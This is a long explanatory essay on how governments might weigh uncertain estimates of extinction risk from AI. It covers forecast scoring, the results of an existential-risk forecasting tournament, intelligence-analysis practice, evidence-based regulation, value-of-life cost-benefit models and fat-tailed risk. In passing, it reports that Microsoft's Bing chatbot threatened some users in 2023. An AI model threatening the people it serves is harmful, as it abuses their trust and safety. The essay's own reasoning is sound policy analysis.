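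Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the Brier score is 0.09 and the logarithmic score is −0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and −1.20. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Neither rule is good at detecting exaggerated fears of rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, the event will almost certainly not happen, and their Brier score will be only 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's. One unlucky weather forecast worsens the score by thousands of times as much.

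Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. G knows it too but never states a probability below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores.

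Narayanan and Kapoor outline the calculation in a footnote but omit some constants, which are filled in here. G's floor matters only for the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%. On those events, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.000033 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, it is a hundred times smaller. Luck also affects the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). It takes about 160 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and 900 billion under the Brier rule, for that standard deviation to fall to the size of F's average advantage over all events.

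These huge numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical 99% of the time and most of the luck would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. A test limited to events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,000 questions. G would expect ten of those events to happen, and only about five would. It would be even easier to detect that someone was wrong to give 1% to one-in-a-million events. Out of 300 independent events, that person would expect three to happen, and almost certainly none would.

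Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But their conclusion about AI still holds, because nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction from AI, and nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that came true. Skill at forecasting earthquakes and bank failures may not carry over to superintelligence.

"Reciprocal scoring" can avoid the long wait to score forecasts by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for AI extinction, because forecasters with little evidence may copy the last published median.

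### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

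| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are only four questions, and a single burst of progress in language models would make the forecasts for all of them wrong. The forecasters also did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

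Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anybody who trusted the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since earlier research had found that domain experts forecast less well. The tournament's results weaken that advice, particularly for AI, where the experts did better. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

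Forecasters' accuracy on 38 questions had correlations close to zero with their estimates of existential risk. Officials therefore can't use these results to choose between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, or to dismiss worried forecasters as bad ones. A real relationship could still exist, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

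Forecasts of AI's abilities can at least be corrected. Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as useful for policy if the milestone has meaning outside the test. They agreed with a 96% forecast on the website Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams. A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating forecasts as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next few years, but a weaker one for forecasts about 2100, which can't be checked for decades.

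### Does distrust of the figures favour doing nothing?

The argument that nobody can justify a 10% estimate of extinction risk applies equally to a 0.01% estimate. A commenter on the 2024 essay made this point, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be sure that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". That claim is a judgement about the probability of extinction with and without restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also call Lina Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high for the "techno-optimist" label she had claimed, so they must have some rough idea of what a reasonable figure would be.

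They answer that the heavier burden falls on people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom. They therefore list several reasons why the estimates may be too high, but none why they may be too low. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A ban on publishing a model's weights, for instance, would deprive many people and companies of something valuable, and the government would owe them a better justification than an estimate based on intuition.

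But permitting a risk also imposes it on people who never agreed to take it. Someone who never uses AI would still die in an extinction. The presumption in favour of freedom is strongest for conduct that doesn't endanger others, and people disagree about whether releasing a very powerful model fits that description. The belief that the danger is negligible is also one that reasonable people can reject.

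The argument from consent doesn't remove the need for evidence. The state can forbid drunk driving because there are records of the crashes it causes. If an imagined victim were enough, people could get any activity banned by describing a disaster it might cause, and policymakers would have to take seriously the forecaster in Narayanan and Kapoor's example who gives an 80% chance of an alien landing. The argument does show that a government that permits the risk also owes people a reason. "The estimates are unreliable" is only part of a reason, because an estimate of zero would be equally unreliable.

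A government should need a stronger justification for a policy that places a greater burden on people. Requiring a company to report its test results burdens people very little, so a credible possibility of disaster may be enough to justify it. Stopping AI development would need a much stronger justification because it would place a heavy burden on many people.

### What governments do with uncertain judgements in war

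Governments already base grave decisions on probabilities that no one can derive from past cases. Friedman notes in *War and Chance* that many scholars and practitioners of foreign policy think it is at best a waste of time to debate uncertain judgements that will often prove wrong. But leaders still have to decide, and if they refuse to state a probability, their decision will still assume one.

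In spring 2011, President Barack Obama asked advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting him said 95%. The agency's Michael Morell said 60%, and others went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that Obama need not have been confused, because a range of probabilities always implies a single one. If an official thinks that 40% and 80% are equally credible, the probability to act on is 60%, and if 80% seems twice as credible as 40%, it is 67%. A simple average of four of the figures Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) is 69%. By the same reasoning, an official in 2022 who found the tournament's 0.38% and 3% equally credible should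 have acted on about 1.7%.

Averaging works only if the experts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by putting the chance that a country will attack its neighbour at 5%. One learns about secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns about unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone who knew about both would probably go higher than either. When experts who share the same evidence still disagree widely, an official can still use their estimates but has to decide how much to trust each expert.

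Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is about the basis for the estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate the probability that a statement is true from the confidence that an analyst has in that probability. A pollster might give a candidate a 50% chance after a rigorous study that found the race level. Somebody who knows nothing about the election might also say 50%. The probabilities are equal, but the pollster has much more reason to be confident. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts:

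- **Reliability of available evidence:** how far the estimate depends on evidence about the case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how much well-informed people could disagree.
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate is likely to change if officials wait and investigate further.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that the AI estimates rest on weak evidence and that opinions about the risk vary widely. They are right about both. In standard decision theory, neither problem would affect the choice, because a 5% chance counts as 5% however weak its basis. But many people think it is wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete evidence, just as it is wrong for a jury to convict somebody on a hunch.

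Two decisions by President George W. Bush support that view. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was probably pursuing nuclear weapons. They relied heavily on his past behaviour and didn't make clear how little direct evidence they had. Morell later wrote that their biggest mistake was failing to ask how confident they were. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could say so only "with low confidence" because nobody had found the rest of the programme. Bush decided not to bomb it.

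Whether waiting would help also mattered in these cases. The Syrian reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching it and lose little by the delay. In the bin Laden case, Obama first asked for more intelligence and got some over the winter, but none of it identified who lived in the compound. By spring there was little more to learn, and every week increased the chance that the occupants would leave. He ordered the raid on weaker evidence than Bush had about Syria.

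Applied to AI, this test doesn't support simply waiting. Governments have a reason to fund more research now if it could change the estimates, and no reason to wait for better ones if it couldn't, as the tournament participants' stubbornness might suggest. Waiting is most attractive when the danger is distant and evidence is arriving anyway, but experts disagree about whether that is true of AI.

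Officials seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officers and civilian officials at the US National War College descriptions of imaginary security decisions, and all three parts of confidence affected their judgements. Governments do act on expert judgement about unprecedented events in war and intelligence, but that doesn't show that they do it well. Political psychologists often argue that security officials are too sure of their judgements, according to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, while other scholars think they are too cautious, and either fault can lead to bad decisions.

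### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Policymakers face the same problem on a larger scale when they choose between regulating too early and too late, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Politicians have often chosen to wait. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 other researchers wrote that year that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

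Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both and reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report that others could learn from. Some harms are also harder to measure, and unprecedented ones leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

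Casper and colleagues also warn that industries facing regulation have used calls for more research as a delaying tactic. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and critics of climate policy used similar language in 1990. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. But the comparison doesn't establish whether a particular risk is real. By 1965, smoking had already caused many deaths that could be counted, which isn't possible for a future loss of control.

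Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is more like process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules, they say, weak evidence is a reason to act, because the rules produce evidence. They list 15 examples, including registering the most capable models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of these at least in part, while the United States and the UK had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

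Casper and colleagues consider two objections to such rules. The rules could burden developers, but the largest companies had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. The rules could also lead to stricter ones later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. But they are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true for registering a model, but it is less obviously true for outside audits, particularly if the rules reach smaller companies.

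In a July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others largely accepted the case for gathering evidence, and this time the article listed authors' company ties. They too mentioned tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release and monitor harms afterwards, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They classed AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as risks with partial evidence, and treated experts' disagreement about them as a reason to gather more evidence.

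They also insisted on measuring marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is sensible for biological weapons, where a government can also protect people by regulating the companies that sell the materials. It is less helpful for loss of control, because search engines don't pose that risk and so provide no baseline to subtract.

By mid-2025 the two groups agreed on most of what governments should do first, and none of it depended on accepting a p(doom) estimate. California's SB 53, which became law that September, is mostly process regulation. The two groups still disagree about costly restrictions meant to prevent harm that may be irreversible. The *Science* article suggests "if-then" protocols, in which people who expect different evidence agree in advance on how to respond to particular findings. These protocols would help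 only if warning signs come before a disaster and companies' tests can detect them in time to act.

### The sceptics' position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out the views behind it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and want to measure progress towards it to give people early warning.

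This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they regarded as both transformative and "normal". They still think that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast AI improves. They criticise many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, for treating superintelligence as so powerful that slow human and organisational change hardly matters. Their four main theses include no probability of catastrophe. They recommend a broad set of defences, with much more attention to society's resilience.

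Resilience is attractive to anyone who distrusts the estimates, because better-protected software or hospitals would be useful even if the risk from AI turned out to be small. But it suits some dangers better than others. A resilient society might recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic, but not from extinction. And the slow-moving institutions that may delay a new medicine for years won't necessarily delay a hacker.

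Kapoor and colleagues are at least running a test that could prove them wrong. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If the agents start to succeed, that will be evidence that AI could soon speed up its own development, and both sceptics and worried researchers could check it. It would not show what such systems would do, which is where the estimates differ most.

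## What does ordinary cost-benefit analysis imply?

Governments routinely put a money value on preventing deaths from familiar hazards such as car crashes and pollution. The same approach could justify spending very large sums to reduce even a small chance of extinction from AI. Richard Posner, an American judge, made an early case for analysing global disasters this way in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, and economists have since applied the method to AI. The calculation is simple, but some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

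### How regulators value a lower risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the dollar amount regulators assign to preventing one expected death. It is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people each pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the VSL. American agencies mostly estimate the actual VSL from how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs.

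The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes.

Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The official guidance is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, but the Trump administration reinstated it in early 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The two versions differ on discounting, which gives costs and benefits less value the further in the future they occur. The 2003 version uses annual rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate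 Policy*.

### From a small probability to $4.4 trillion

Take the US population as 340 million and the VSL as $13 million, slightly below the current official figure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and a policy would remove a tenth of that risk. The chance of extinction falls by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 340,000 expected American deaths:

340 million × 1% × 1/10 × $13 million ≈ $4.4 trillion

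| Risk without the policy | Expected deaths prevented | Value | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,400 | $44 billion | $130 |
| 1% | 340,000 | $4.4 trillion | $13,000 |
| 10% | 3.4 million | $44 trillion | $130,000 |

A policy passes the test if it costs less than the value in its row. Counting foreigners' lives would increase the total, since Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

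Doubling any input doubles the answer, but some inputs are much more uncertain than others. The population is known. For 2021, the Department of Transportation gave a VSL range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, a little over a factor of two. If the deaths would otherwise happen in ten years, discounting at 7% cuts the $4.4 trillion by about half, and at 3% by a quarter. The risk without the policy varies by a factor of a thousand in the table, and published estimates vary even more. The policy could remove anywhere from none to a large part of the risk, and a bad policy could increase it.

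### Do governments already spend too little?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if only people alive today count. They consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

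They then propose a ten-year package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. This prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
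2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if it counts only them. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

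Most of the money would go to pandemic protection, which is the easiest part to defend because they calculate that it would pay for itself just by making another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. Research on AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade. It has no similar track record, but it is cheap. Their method implies that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

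The weak step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this "a low bar", and it may well be, but that is their judgement and they have no measurement to support it.

### What share of national income?

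*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that $100,000 is more than 5% of GDP per head each year.

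In Jones's model, people divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. They choose *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the well-being people get from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts the future. Spending more on safety reduces both consumption and the chance of extinction. The best level is the one at which the last dollar does equal good either way, which gives the rule:

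s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income to spend is *s*. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries deliberately low values, with η at 0.01, δ at 1% and *v* at 180, and finds that spending should be 1.8% of GDP.

The full model also needs an assumption about how the risk responds to money:

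δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Money can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly. With Jones's baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. The last column below gives the result when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending, share of GDP |
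|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future generations counted | None | One | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

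These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth only about 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. The equations appear to treat ten years of spending as a single year's loss of consumption. If the full cost were counted, the optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

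Officials therefore shouldn't quote the 15.8% or the 8.1%. But the correction doesn't show that spending on AI safety is wasteful, because it is also a guess that removing half of the removable risk would take a whole year's GDP. If the first few billion dollars of research achieve much more than that guess implies, they could easily be worth spending.

### Can a price based on small risks cover everyone's death?

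People's choices show what they will pay to avoid risks of death of around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the value per life this implies by a whole population can give an absurd total that nobody could pay. At $13 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion, or about 150 years of US GDP.

The method is most reliable in the first row of the worked example, where removing a tenth of a 0.01% risk lowers each person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000. Regulators routinely value changes of that size. In the last row, the change is 1 in 100 and the value is $130,000 per person, far more than most people could pay in a year. A model like Jones's accounts for this by treating each further dollar given up as a greater loss as people become poorer. The $44 trillion is therefore best read as a sign that the reduction in risk is worth a great deal, not as an amount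 to spend.

Posner also doubted that willingness to pay is proportional to risk when the risk is very small. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court should stop a particle accelerator that might conceivably destroy the Earth, he thought people might want no compensation at all for bearing minuscule risks. *The Black Hole Case* objects that cost-benefit analysis is useful precisely because it protects decisions from people's irrational reactions to risk. Using a standard value of $5 million per life, it finds that the analysis looks "extremely unfavorable" for accelerators. If Posner is right, the figures for AI are too high for very small risks, but a change in risk of 1 in 100,000 isn't small enough for this to matter much.

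The method also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones (2023) acknowledges in *The A.I. Dilemma* that many people feel the two are different. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths will find the figures above too low.

### What would the policy achieve?

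At $13 million per life, a $1 billion policy breaks even if it prevents 77 expected American deaths. If the danger is extinction, the policy needs to lower the probability of extinction by only 1 in 4.4 million. No test could detect such a small change, so almost any policy with a plausible rationale will pass a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis can then show that the problem deserves money, but not which safety programmes are useful.

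Published assumptions about effectiveness differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP (about $29 trillion) lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about 30 times as much per dollar. Their figure, however, covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The Delphi panel's estimates imply that sensible precautions would remove nearly half of the risk from dangerous AI capabilities.

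In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) avoid the problem by asking what complete safety would be worth. They find that a government acting in everyone's interest would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their figure is a ceiling on what to pay for complete safety, not an estimate of what any available policy is worth.

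A policy can also backfire. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause in AI development might do so. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly afterwards. A policy that raised a 1% risk to 1.1% would do $4.4 trillion of damage, by the same arithmetic used to value a successful policy.

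Officials can partly avoid this difficulty by comparing policies with one another. If two programmes cost the same, officials need to know only which is likely to reduce the risk more.

### Delay costs lives and income too

If AI could cure diseases or make people much richer, slowing it down has a cost, and a fair analysis must include it. Jones's 2023 paper weighs these benefits against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a constant annual chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

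value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual extinction risk

The left side is about 6 for an average American today. With an annual risk of 1%, the right side is 10, which is larger, so some AI-driven growth is worth the danger. With a risk of 2%, it is 5, which is smaller, so people should stop pursuing that growth at once. Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up".

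If running an AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, how long people should run it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster. Under one common assumption, even infinite income would raise yearly well-being only from 6 units to 7, and people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

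Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. Under the same common assumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, they should accept up to 29%. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) shows that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can grow without advanced AI. It also considers pausing deployment to work on safety.

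Analysts can use the VSL to price the delay. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as Jones assumes, each year of delay would mean 1.7 million more American deaths, a loss of $22 trillion at $13 million each. A delay of about ten weeks would cancel out the $4.4 trillion gained by removing a tenth of a 1% extinction risk. This comparison overstates the cost of delay, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old and have fewer years to lose. It also assumes a medical revolution, which has no more of a track record than extinction does. But it shows why a reporting rule, which delays almost nothing, can pass a cost-benefit test that a long moratorium fails.

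Bostrom makes the strongest case against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. If it kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live for about another 1,400 years, compared with 40 now. Launching it at once with a probability *p* of killing everyone would increase life expectancy if

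(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *p* below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after AI (1/40 and 1/1,400) and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If the danger halves every year, people should wait until it is about 3%. If it falls by 10% a year, they should launch at 19%, and if it falls by only 1% a year, at 69%. Slow progress on safety is a reason to launch sooner in this model, because people die while they wait and get little in return.

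In most versions of the model, the optimal delay is no more than a few years. Discounting the future at 3% a year usually lengthens it. Bostrom advises moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then slowly toward its full release. He thinks a pause would be most useful between those two points, when researchers can study the system itself.

Bostrom doesn't present the 97% as a policy recommendation. The model considers only people alive today and, in its simplest form, treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When a reader objected in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the calculation has almost no relevance for policy, Bostrom replied that looking only at existing people's interests is one part of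 a fuller moral view. The model also implies that older people should want AI sooner, but Häggström, writing at 58 in *Full Speed Ahead*, says that arguing for faster AI development is "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Do future generations count?

Discounting makes little difference to a disaster expected within ten years, but it can reduce the value placed on people who live much later to almost nothing. If saving a life is valued at $13 million, saving one a century from now is worth about $15,000 today at the official rate of 7%, $680,000 at 3% and $1.8 million at 2%. The rescinded 2023 guidance used even lower rates for the distant future, falling to 1.1% for effects after 2164, according to Bergeson & Campbell. At today's official rates, later generations add only modestly to the case for preventing extinction. Without discounting, they could outweigh everything else because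 there may be so many of them.

Counting future people usually favours caution. In Jones's 2023 paper, if AI makes people richer without extending their lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the discount rate does, even if AI brings infinite wealth. But if AI halves the death rate, a very low discount rate makes a risk of more than 90% acceptable. This is partly because fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%. Officials who want to protect future people therefore also have to decide whether a larger population is better.

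Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base their policy on concern for future generations. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those people never to exist, a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would vote them out. Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much to contribute. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

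They argue that this restraint would lose little, because the best precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones achieve less. Suppose a pandemic can end civilisation only if a pathogen escapes and then spreads out of control, and each step has a 10% chance. The total risk is 1%. A precaution that halves the first chance lowers the total by 0.5 percentage points, but another that halves the second then lowers it by only 0.25. This reasoning works well for precautions that overlap, but it is less convincing for a long halt to AI development, which might remove a danger that cheaper measures barely reduce.

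## Should the worst cases count for more than their expected cost?

In an expected-cost calculation, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as the certain loss of $1 billion. But homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss from fire, because losing a house would hurt them far more than the premiums do. Some economists and lawyers think governments should give catastrophes extra weight for similar reasons. Critics reply that governments would then spend heavily on disasters that will almost certainly never happen.

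### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The most ambitious argument for giving the worst cases extra weight began with climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) tried to show with his "dismal theorem" that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no upper limit. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other dangers the theorem might cover.

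Like Jones's model, the argument assumes that an extra dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, a little extra future consumption is worth C^(−γ), where γ measures aversion to loss. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would be 100 times as valuable after a disaster that cut consumption to a tenth, and 10,000 times as valuable after one that cut it to a hundredth.

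The other ingredient is uncertainty about extremes. A probability distribution has a thin tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares two curves for how much the Earth would warm if greenhouse gases doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve, 20,000 times the 7 in 10 million on the thin-tailed one.

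The theorem combines the two ideas. If y is the growth in the logarithm of consumption, f(y) is its probability distribution and β discounts the future, then

expected value of an extra future dollar = β × ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

1. Suppose that y follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, and that everyone knows how wide the curve is. The expected value is then finite.
2. In practice, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so they must average over many possible widths, including very large ones.
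3. That average is a different distribution, the Student-t. It looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.
4. Far out in the bad tail, each doubling of the size of the fall in y divides its probability by a fixed number but squares the value of an extra dollar. The value eventually outruns the probability, and the total grows without limit.

Taken literally, this means people should sacrifice almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst possible future. No finite number of observations changes this result.

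Nobody can budget for an infinite loss, so Weitzman caps it by choosing a level of consumption at which civilisation ends. He derives that level from λ, a price for survival that resembles the value of a statistical life but covers civilisation. His formulas imply that, with γ at 2, people should give up this share of their consumption to remove a probability *p* of the end:

pλ / (1 + pλ)

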